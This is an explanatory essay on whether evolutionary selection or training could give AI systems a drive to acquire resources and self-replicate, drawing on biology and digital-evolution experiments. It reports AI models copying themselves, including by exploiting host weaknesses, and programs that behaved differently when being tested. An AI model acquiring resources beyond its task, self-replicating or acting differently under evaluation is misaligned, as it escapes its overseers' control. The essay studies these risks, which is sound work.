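# Does an AI system's training lineage shape its tendency to acquire resources and spread?

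## What an expansionary drive is and where it could come from

Bacteria, computer worms and AI systems can all take over more of their surroundings. A bacterium in a dish of nutrients divides until the nutrients run out. A worm, a program that sends copies of itself across a network, can reach thousands of machines within hours. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might rent more computing power than its job requires or copy its own files to a second server. These cases look similar from outside, but their histories differ. The bacterium descends from cells that divided faster than others. The worm spreads because a programmer wrote instructions for spreading. The language model was shaped by training that scored it on text and tasks. Researchers disagree about how much this difference in history matters for how AI systems will behave.

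An expansionary drive is a stable tendency to gain resources or make more copies of oneself, beyond what the assigned task needs. For an AI system, the resources could be computing power, money, data or passwords. A system's training lineage is the chain of processes that produced it: its ancestors, training data and methods, and the choices people made about which versions to keep. The practical worry is competition for resources that people and AI systems share. A system that copies itself efficiently would in time take some that people need to survive, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research of a 2026 paper on AI evolution.

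### Ability, act and tendency

A system may be able to do something without tending to do it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether nine leading language models could write a program that trains a small new language model, which then writes out the same program. Five of the nine produced a program that worked and whose offspring also worked. The models were asked to do this, so the result doesn't show whether any of them would do it unasked.

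If an AI system copies itself once, that is stronger evidence of an expansionary drive than the ability alone. It does not establish a drive, because one episode does not show whether the system would do it again in a different setting. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and another in which they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

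Tendencies only show up across many situations, and measuring them takes a different tool. Psychologists often model the chance that a test-taker solves a problem as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the problem, a sets how steeply the curve climbs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On this curve more ability never hurts. A tendency can hurt in both directions, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiplied two such curves. One rises past a lower limit l and the other falls past an upper limit u:

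P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and the system is likely to succeed only if θ is between the limits. Their example is a system that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red makes it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, it can have a much stronger preference for red and still succeed.

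The four tendencies tested were colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and readiness to answer without knowing. Expansion was not among them, but it too can have a lower and an upper limit. An agent that runs a busy website has to acquire servers when traffic rises, and it fails at the job if it never does. If it keeps acquiring servers after traffic has fallen, it has passed the upper limit, and "beyond what the assigned task needs" refers to that excess.

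A model's ability is a poor guide to its tendencies. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for unsafe tendencies that includes self-proliferation, compared models' scores with their general ability as ranked on the public leaderboard LMArena. The correlation between ability and safety was about 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Some developers use the word "propensity" more narrowly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, uses it for unsafe tendencies that emerge without anyone explicitly teaching them. Here, an expansionary drive can be taught or untaught, because its origin is the point in dispute.

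### Four possible origins

Organisms got their drives through reproduction. If variants that gather more resources leave more copies, and the copies resemble their parents, the tendency becomes common even though no one intended it. A single system's behaviour cannot show that a drive arose this way, so the evidence has to come from the lineage. The tendency should become more common over the generations and appear in descendants that nobody instructed to gather resources. It should not spread in a comparison population where copying does not depend on behaviour. It may also persist where it does not help with the system's task, since it did not arise by being useful for that task.

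A designer can also write the tendency in. The worm is a clear example, and another would be an AI agent whose owner tells it to earn money and open new accounts without limit. If the tendency was written in, it can be tested by deleting the line of code or the sentence in the instructions, which should stop the spreading.

A system might instead expand because it has worked out that its goal requires it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for many different final goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats this line in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but objects that the thesis rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. If expansion arises this way, a system should expand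 only when doing so helps it reach its goal. An agent that buys computing time to finish a proof should stop when it has enough, and an agent with a very different goal should also buy computing time whenever it would help.

The last possible origin is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that hoard, conquer and cling to life. Eric Drexler, an engineer, calls this the mimicry channel in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He expects patterns learned this way to be "contextual and modifiable", unlike the drives around which evolution organised animals. One could test this by holding the usefulness of extra resources fixed and changing only the surrounding text. If a model acquires servers when the prompt reads like a thriller about a runaway computer, but not when the same task is written as an office memo, imitation is the more likely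 explanation. If imitation is the cause, retraining the model without such stories should also weaken the behaviour.

Real cases will mix these sources. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) gives the example of computer viruses, which an intelligent designer crafts and which often do not mutate. The most infectious ones still survive, so selection acts on what was designed. Training could also turn a means into a habit. If a system repeatedly earns high scores by gathering resources, it might keep gathering them after this has stopped being useful. An experimenter who tested only for usefulness would then misjudge where the behaviour began. Behavioural tests therefore need to be combined with training records that cover the data, the rewards and the versions the developer discarded.

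### How developers make and copy language models

A neural network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights start out close to random, and gradient training adjusts them in small steps to improve a score. At each step, a program compares the network's output on a new batch of examples with the desired output, computes which small change to each weight would improve the score, and makes all the changes at once.

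Developers do this in stages, which are described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The first is pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing in almost any voice.

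Fine-tuning comes afterwards, when developers train an existing model further on new data, such as a large collection of X-ray images, or on a new objective. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

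The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer runs it. Developers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser and feeds the results back in. A system that can plan and act this way with little human supervision is an agent. An agent's expansionary drive could come from the weights or from the instructions that the scaffolding supplies, and someone who copies one does not necessarily copy the other.

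Whoever has a model's weights can run and modify it. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, make an exact copy and fine-tune it. A modified copy that then develops separately is called a fork. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones, which is called distillation, so a model can have descendants that share none of its weights.

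*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the units that evolve. People copy, modify, keep in service or abandon these models. Fine-tuning, distillation and the training of a successor take the place of reproduction, which gives models something like family trees. The adjustment of weights within one training run counts as development, comparable to the growth of a single organism.

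### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three conditions: members of the population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). His original wording required fitness itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed with a simple case that this is stricter than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and children resemble their parents in height, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then.

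Natural selection can act on things that are not alive. Lewontin wrote that "any entities in nature" with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and his examples include bare molecules. Spiegelman and his colleagues put strands of RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, a resistant variant doubled in 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The faster copier takes over even though RNA has no goals, and which strand copies faster depends on the surroundings. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in unlimited broth, the one that divides sooner will make up an ever larger share.

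Fitness is the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves relative to others, whatever the cause. It depends on how quickly individuals reproduce as well as how many offspring each has. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. One individual of type A becomes 1,024 in ten days, while one of type B becomes 32.

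A replicator is anything whose structure is passed on to its copies and affects how often it is copied. Following David Hull, philosophers of biology distinguish it from an interactor, which deals with the environment directly and does well or badly there (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). For AI, the weights file is the obvious replicator and the running agent is the interactor.

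Hintze points out that a model which duplicates its own weights file replicates but does not evolve, because the copies are identical. Selection could still act on differences between existing models, but new variants would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from fine-tuning. Hintze discusses copying followed by fine-tuning as one way for a language model to reproduce, but did not test it.

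On Godfrey-Smith's account, selection can work on variation that someone has steered. It can therefore work on the differences fine-tuning produces, even though a developer picks the data and the changes are not random mutations. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model how much faster a population can adapt when descendants inherit what their parents learned, which they call Lamarckian evolution. In their model, adaptation is faster still when the agents generate and test variants of themselves. A fine-tuned fork inherits its parent's learning in the Lamarckian way.

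Lewontin's conditions also don't specify who or what does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control which systems get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and no one has that control. Boudry notes that dogs meet all three conditions, yet most are meek because breeders wanted meek dogs and kept biters from reproducing. A population of AI models could likewise meet all three conditions without becoming more expansionary, because the outcome depends on what makes one variant leave more copies than another. The boundary between the two scenarios is hard to draw in practice, and Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), complain that regulators have no measurable way to draw it.

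Researchers disagree about whether and why AI systems would develop an expansionary drive. Drexler and the AI researcher Yann LeCun expect no built-in survival drive in systems that natural selection did not shape. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable system pursuing a goal would come to seek resources, regardless of its lineage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, holds that competition between companies and between armies is already a form of natural selection and will produce the drive in AI systems.

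## How natural selection gives organisms drives to grow and reproduce

Suppose half the beetles in a field carry a gene variant that makes them forage a little longer each evening. They eat more and so lay more eggs. A beetle with the variant leaves 1.2 surviving offspring on average, and a beetle without it leaves 0.8. Assume for simplicity that each beetle has one parent and inherits that parent's type. Then 50 beetles of each type leave 60 offspring that forage late and 40 that don't, so the variant's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one generation. It reaches 0.69 in the next, and after ten generations about 98% of the beetles forage late, even though no individual beetle has changed its habits.

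### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a general formula for such changes in the early 1970s. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz).

Here z is any measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. A parent's relative fitness w is its number of offspring divided by the population's average, so w averages 1. Δz is the change from a parent's trait to the average among its own offspring, and E is an average over all parents.

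Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait and the number of offspring are unrelated. For the beetles, let z be 1 for late foragers and 0 for the rest, so the average of z is the late foragers' share. The covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, which here is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. It also equals the fitness advantage, 0.4, times the variance of the trait, 0.25. If every beetle already foraged late, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the late foragers' share.

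The other term, E(w·Δz), covers transmission, meaning anything that makes offspring differ systematically from their parents, such as mutation. It is zero if the beetles' offspring always inherit their parents' foraging habit. If one in ten of the late foragers' offspring fails to inherit the habit, the term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the share of late foragers rises only to 0.54. If one in six fails to inherit it, transmission cancels selection and the share stays at 0.5.

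To prove this, we subtract the parents' average from the offspring average. If parent i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population, the parents' average is Σqᵢzᵢ. Each parent counts in proportion to its offspring, so the offspring average is Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). The difference is Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ, which is the covariance of w and z because w averages 1, plus Σqᵢwᵢ Δzᵢ, which is the transmission term.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that when the trait is fitness itself, selection raises average fitness by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. For the beetles that is 0.04, and average offspring number rises from 1.00 to 1.04. Selection alone can therefore never lower average fitness in this model, but mutation can, because most mutations are harmful. A type that reproduces very fast can even lose to a slower type if most of its mutants fail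 and most of the slower type's mutants do well.

Some biologists think the Price equation is true but uninformative. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that it is an identity and that following a population through many generations takes further assumptions. Gardner defends it as a useful definition of selection that was never meant to be a forecast. The critics are right that algebra can't establish whether foraging late raises fitness, and a biologist has to count eggs to find out. But the equation does show that the quantity to measure is the covariance between appetite and fitness. If it is positive, selection favours a bigger appetite.

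### Why animals want food and sex

Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, but animals don't want only descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explore why in *Information, evolution and utility*, which models an agent that can accept or reject an option such as a meal. The agent has noisy information about how each choice affects its chance of surviving to reproduce. Reproducing is worth 1 to it, and eating is worth some amount y in itself. If the agent interprets its information flawlessly, it does best when y is zero, meaning that it wants only descendants. If it makes mistakes, some liking or dislike for eating itself will almost always do better.

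Real animals are far from perfect. A mutation can easily make carrots taste slightly better, and if animals that eat carrots have more young, the taste for carrots spreads. It would be much harder to evolve a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effect on births. An animal also can't learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy young, because it doesn't live long enough.

Robson and Robalino (2025) quantify that last problem in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the reverse odds. An individual that tries each once, keeps whichever gave more offspring and flips a coin if they tie will settle on B a third of the time. It then averages 14/9 offspring, against 15/9 for an individual born preferring A. This 7% advantage compounds, so after ten generations the lineage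 with the inborn preference is about twice as large.

Biologists call hunger, fear and sexual desire proximate drives, because they respond directly to what an animal can sense now and only indirectly to how many descendants it leaves. These drives also outlast the conditions that favoured them, so people still struggle not to overeat where food is plentiful. Hunger fits the definition of an expansionary drive quite well in that it continues beyond what the body needs.

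### The unbroken chain

Growth multiplies across generations, so one generation without offspring ends a lineage. A lineage that only replaces itself each generation will outlast one that triples for nine generations and leaves no offspring in the tenth. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* (Michael Price and James Jones, 2020) illustrates this with herders in northern Kenya, who keep both goats and camels even though goat herds grow about three times as fast. A household with a mixed herd, mostly of camels, has a nearly 70% chance of lasting over the long term, compared with 0.4% for a household with only goats.

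Every ancestor of every organism alive today reproduced. Drexler, in *The Resource Frame*, traces this ancestry back through billions of years of physically copied DNA and calls self-preservation "a precondition for everything else". Sharp eyes or a good memory can spread only through animals that live long enough to breed, so organisms inherit these along with traits that help them survive. But selection favors survival only as far as it helps organisms reproduce. Pacific salmon, for example, stop eating, swim upriver to spawn, and die after spawning.

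### When taking less leaves more descendants

So far, taking more has meant leaving more offspring. Often it doesn't, and then selection can favour restraint.

One reason is kinship. An animal that leaves food for a neighbour loses offspring, but if the neighbour carries the same gene variant, the variant may gain overall. W. D. Hamilton's rule is that such behaviour spreads if

−c + br > 0,

where c is the fitness the animal gives up, b is the fitness its neighbour gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population. For full siblings r is usually 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays only if the sibling gains more than two. Gardner derives the rule from the Price equation by splitting the link between trait and fitness into the effect of an animal's own behaviour (−c) and the effect of its partner's (b), weighted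 by how alike the two are (r).

The same covariance also splits into a part between groups and a part within them. In a hypothetical example, two patches hold ten animals each. The first has eight restrained eaters and two greedy ones, and its food lasts, so the restrained leave 2.0 offspring each and the greedy 2.2. The second has two restrained eaters and eight greedy ones, and its food soon runs short, so the restrained leave 0.8 each and the greedy 1.0. The greedy leave more offspring per animal in both patches, but across the two patches the restrained leave 17.6 in total and the greedy 12.4, so the restrained share rises from 50% to 59%. If all twenty animals fed in one place, the greedy would keep their advantage of 0.2 and restraint would decline. Biologists argued for decades over whether kin selection or group selection explained such cases. Gardner thinks there was largely nothing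 to dispute, because both are ways of dividing up the same quantity.

Whether a gene gives a virus an advantage can depend on whether the virus grows alongside others that lack the gene. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* describes an experiment with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, engineered to carry a gene for an enzyme that helps phages infect bacteria protected by a capsule. The enzyme floats free, so any phage nearby can benefit from it. The phage with the gene multiplied more than the ordinary kind when the two were grown separately, but did worse when they were grown together.

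Parasites face a further limit, because they can destroy what they live on. A strain that multiplies faster inside its host may infect more new hosts per day, but it may also kill the host sooner. In a simple model, each infected host passes the infection on to

R = β / (α + γ)

others, where β is the number of new infections per day, α is the rate at which the parasite kills its host (its virulence) and γ is the rate at which infections end for other reasons. Suppose a mild strain infects 0.2 hosts a day for ten days, a harsher one 0.5 a day for six days, and a deadly one 0.8 a day for two. They cause 2, 3 and 1.6 new infections. The harsher strain does best, so the trade-off limits virulence without removing it.

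According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and tests, most models predict milder parasites where hosts or parasites move around less. A virulent strain uses up the susceptible hosts around it, and if it can't travel, it stops spreading because the hosts nearby are already infected. *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, by Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), reports that local migration favoured less infectious phages in a test with the phage T4 and its bacterial host.

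The prediction has exceptions. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* presents a theoretical model of host populations that differ from place to place in movement, birth rate, carrying capacity or loss of immunity. In the model, these differences always push parasites towards greater virulence. Relatedness is also a less reliable guide to virulence than biologists once thought. They had long predicted that closely related parasites sharing a host would harm it less, but Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues describe a "paradigm shift" away from that simple view.

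### Bacteria that evolved restraint

Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, watched restraint evolve in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They used three strains: one produces two toxins, one is sensitive to them, and one is resistant. As in rock–paper–scissors, the producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. Resistance slows growth, and bacteria often make up for such losses through later mutations, so the researchers expected the resistant strain to evolve faster growth and wanted to know what would hold it back.

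Each community lived in 192 small wells of broth. Every 12 hours the researchers diluted all the wells 40-fold into fresh broth, and each well had a one-in-three chance of receiving a drop from another well. In some communities the drop came only from one of the four adjacent wells, and in others it could come from any well. In a third set-up the resistant strain lived alone in 96 wells, and drops came only from adjacent wells. Each set-up had five replicates, which ran for 36 transfers, or 18 days. The team then took eight resistant bacteria from every replicate and grew them in competition with their common ancestor.

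The resistant bacteria from communities with local migration were the weakest competitors of the three sets (P = 0.0036). Letting the bacteria migrate anywhere produced faster growers, and so did removing the other two strains.

This happens because fast growth helps a cell but harms its patch. A mutant that grows faster takes over its patch of resistant bacteria. The patch then overruns the neighbouring toxin producers, which had been killing the sensitive strain, so the sensitive strain moves in and displaces the mutant's descendants. Local migration leaves those descendants exposed to this, whereas migration across all the wells has already spread them elsewhere.

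Nahum and colleagues checked several other explanations. The number of cell divisions did not differ significantly between the treatments, so the slower-growing bacteria had not simply had fewer generations in which to evolve. Local migration alone can't be the cause either, because the fastest growers came from the resistant strain living alone, where migration was also local. A more serious possibility is that the other strains split the resistant population into separate patches, which would slow the spread of any useful mutation. In computer simulations, this accounted for only part of the effect in the short run. When the simulation shuffled the resistant patches at every step, faster growth evolved. The experiment covers one species under artificial conditions, and the bacteria were restrained only relative to those in the other treatments. Still, it is good evidence that selection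 alone can hold back growth in organisms that cannot foresee the consequences of growing too fast.

Bacteria and viruses can expand or show restraint without brains, so neither requires intelligence. Both tendencies depend on which things reproduce and under what conditions. Animal breeders can change these factors, which can also change inside a single body. Most cells in a dog divide only as the body's controls allow, and their descendants die with the dog. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a tumour whose cells escaped those controls and now pass from dog to dog as a separate lineage, mutating and undergoing selection over many generations. A tumour cell is no more intelligent than the healthy cell it came from, but its success now depends on its own descendants rather than on the dog's puppies.

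## Computer programs that evolved to copy themselves

Natural selection can act on computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, as it did on Spiegelman's strands of RNA. Researchers have run populations of such programs since about 1990. They can save the ancestors and read them instruction by instruction to tell which abilities a programmer wrote and which evolved later.

The field grew out of Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs that compete for the memory of a simulated computer. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the best strategy was to write a program that copies itself. Steen Rasmussen released such programs into a simulated computer to see whether they would evolve. The programs overwrote their neighbors as they copied themselves, and the populations quickly died out.

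### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program had a block of memory that no other program could overwrite, but programs could still read and run one another's code.

Ray wrote the first program, called the ancestor, while debugging the simulator, and gave it no ability except copying itself. It had 80 instructions, but 48 of them did nothing when run and served only as markers. The ancestor located the markers at its start and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and requested a free block of memory of that length. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and ran a "divide" instruction, which turned the copy into an independent program.

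Programs competed for memory and processor time. The simulator gave each one a short turn on the processor. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting programs. It usually deleted the oldest first, but programs that made many errors were deleted sooner. A single ancestor filled the memory with about 375 copies. The simulator also flipped a random bit for roughly every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and flipped bits across the whole memory at a lower rate.

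Programs that could not copy themselves alone typically appeared within a few million executed instructions. One had 45 instructions, and Ray worked out how a single flipped bit could produce it. The flip turns the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for "end". The mutated program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring lack the copying routine. When an offspring tries to run the routine, the search for the routine's marker continues into neighbouring memory. If an ancestor lies close enough, the offspring uses the ancestor's routine to copy itself.

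Ray called these programs parasites. They have less code to copy than their hosts, so they multiply faster while hosts are common. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to use it. Their errors pile up, and the reaper deletes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

Later, 79-instruction programs appeared that resisted the parasite, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could persist alongside them. Ray also found what he called hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite then uses its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Within this population, 61-instruction programs spread, which could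 copy themselves only when next to a similar program. Then 27-instruction cheaters appeared, which sat between two such neighbours and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

Ray wrote Tierra's copying routine himself, so selection did not create the programs' tendency to copy. But selection did produce programs that used other programs' code and processor time, which nobody had programmed them to do. Ray's explanation is that whatever makes the copies also determines what counts as fitness. In most simulations of evolution, the simulator copies programs that meet its author's criteria. Tierra's programs copied themselves, so any change that led to more copies could spread, even one Ray had not anticipated.

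Ray's rules still affected which changes helped a program spread. If every program gets equally long turns, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. If long programs get more than their share of processor time, they have the advantage, and one such run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. The parasites also depended on the rule that programs may run each other's code.

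### Avida

The physicist Christoph Adami admired Tierra but wanted a system for controlled experiments like those Richard Lenski runs on evolving bacteria, as he explains in *Digital Evolution*. In 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida, which became the most widely used system of its kind, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Like Tierra, Avida starts from a hand-written program that copies itself. The main difference is that programs in Avida earn extra processor time by performing calculations the researcher has chosen.

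*Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes a common version with nine rewarded logic operations, such as NOT and AND. A program that can do one of them runs more instructions per unit of time, so it finishes its next copy sooner. The ability spreads only because it speeds up copying. In *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution*, programs evolved several such abilities when 10 operations were rewarded, but no genes beyond those for copying when none were.

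Avida therefore lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes the population as adapting both to self-reproduction and to a fitness landscape that the researcher imposes. The researcher can reward arithmetic only by making programs that perform it copy themselves faster, and a program that found another way to copy faster would also spread.

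### Copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without an ancestor program, filling a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs were in BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Some instructions move a pointer, and others copy a byte from one place to another.

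In each epoch, the simulator pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the combined code and cuts it in two again. During the run, each program can overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing scores the programs, and their number never changes, so a program can spread only by overwriting others.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. To check whether the copiers had been there from the start, they also did runs of only 128 epochs, where a takeover happened 3 times in 1,000. Adding one hand-written copier raised the rate to 22%, so even a working copier usually disappeared before it could spread. Takeovers were about as frequent with random mutation switched off. The researchers concluded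 that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs a program through five generations beside random bytes and counts how much of it survives. This let them measure when the first copier appeared separately from when copiers took over. In the BFF soup, the first copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random. Random drawing took 450,000 programs when half the bytes were instructions.

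Changing a few bytes at a time could also find copiers with fewer programs than the soup needed, but only with tuning. With one byte in 200 changing per step, the search took 1.9 million programs when new bytes were drawn from a mixture chosen to favour copiers, and 950 million when all byte values were equally likely. Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in another language, Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

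Mutation alone cannot make a copier common, because programs that never meet cannot overwrite each other. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the soup from copying newly combined pieces of code, and copiers still appeared but did not take over. So chance can produce the first copier, which then spreads by copying itself.

Self-copying programs seem to arise more often in languages where they can be shorter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that in a version of Forth that allows a one-byte copier, copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier they could write took 60 bytes, and none arose in billions of executions. None arose in a variant with a 25-byte copier either. Yet when the researchers added a hand-written copier to a population of programs in either language, copiers often took over quickly, so copying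 can spread easily even in a language where it rarely begins.

### When the programs also have a job

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in the instructions of the Z80 microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answers was certain to be selected to run with a partner (unless it used many steps), while the others had a 30% chance. The researchers did not copy programs as a reward for right answers.

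Programs that could copy themselves overwrote those that could not, even ones that calculated well. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The task also affected how copying evolved, because these compact copiers took over faster when correct answers gave programs more opportunities to run.

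In a comparison system, the simulator copied each program it selected exactly over that program's partner, so the programs no longer needed their own copying code. They solved more of the harder tasks than the self-copying programs did. A researcher who wanted only programs that calculate well would choose this system.

Cicala and colleagues also made programs less likely to be selected if they used many steps during the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early during the test but not when running with a partner. Their behaviour came to depend on one of the processor's storage slots, which almost always held a nonzero number during the test and always held zero otherwise. Some lineages used the same cue to skip the start of their copying routine during the test. Anyone who watched only the test would have missed part of how these programs copied themselves, although the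 programs did not understand that they were being tested.

### Language models and Core War

Random changes break most programs, but a language model can make changes that are likely to work. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write and modify programs for the game Core War. The programs, called warriors, share a memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior dies when all its processes have crashed. It can scatter crash-causing instructions through the memory, scan for opponents or copy itself to several places.

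The researchers scored warrior i in a battle of N warriors lasting T steps as

Fitness = Σₜ (N/T) · Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t),

where A(t) is 1 if a warrior is alive at step t and 0 if it is dead. At each step, the surviving warriors share N/T points equally. If two warriors both last to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. A warrior therefore gains both by surviving and by eliminating others.

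The search software keeps an archive of warriors, grouped into types by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. It picks one at random, has the language model modify it, and keeps the new version if the archive has no warrior of that type or if the new version scores higher than the current one. After many such steps, the best warrior joins the list of opponents that warriors have to beat in the next round.

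Warriors that the model wrote without any selection beat only 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors on average. Evolving a separate warrior against each human-designed one produced a collection that could beat or tie 96.3% of them, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. Over repeated rounds, warriors became better against human-designed opponents they had not faced before. Across 96 runs, their behaviour also became more alike, while their code stayed just as varied.

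This is a breeder scenario, even though the programs fight and some replicate, because the researchers control all of the selection. They wrote the scoring rule, and their software determines which warriors have descendants. If a warrior fills the memory with copies of itself, none of them carry over to the next battle unless it scores well enough to enter the archive.

Even so, this breeding favoured a kind of expansion. Warriors that started many processes tended to score best, probably because an opponent has to stop every one of them. Kumar and colleagues found this by averaging scores across different opponents, which they call a rough heuristic. The researchers had rewarded survival, and multiplying processes helped warriors survive even though nobody had asked for it.

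### Why spreading paid

In Tierra and the BFF soup, the programs made the copies, so any instruction that led to more copies was passed on with them. In the comparison system of Cicala and colleagues, the simulator made the copies, so instructions for copying gave a program no advantage.

Programs competed for limited space. In BFF, a program that never overwrites its neighbours is eventually overwritten by one that copies itself. In Tierra, memory was full for most of each run, so a new program needed space that the reaper had taken from an old one, and using another program's processor time became a way to leave more descendants.

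Tierra had no outside judge, so nobody could reject a program for spreading in an unwanted way. Ray did not set out to breed parasites, but nothing in Tierra's rules removed programs for being parasitic. As the Core War results show, though, a judge is only a safeguard if the scoring penalises expansion or at least doesn't reward it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a broader claim in the abstract of *Evolvable AI*, reprinted by The Living Library. They write that when systems in an ecosystem scenario copy themselves for their own benefit, this "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in the simplest systems. Tierra is good evidence for cheating and parasitism, but these depended on access to other programs' code. Programs in Avida have private memory, as Kumar and colleagues note, so they can't use other programs' code as Tierra's parasites did.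 The evidence for deception is weaker. The closest example is the Z80 programs that behaved differently under test and so received a lower penalty for running time.

### Small worlds that stall

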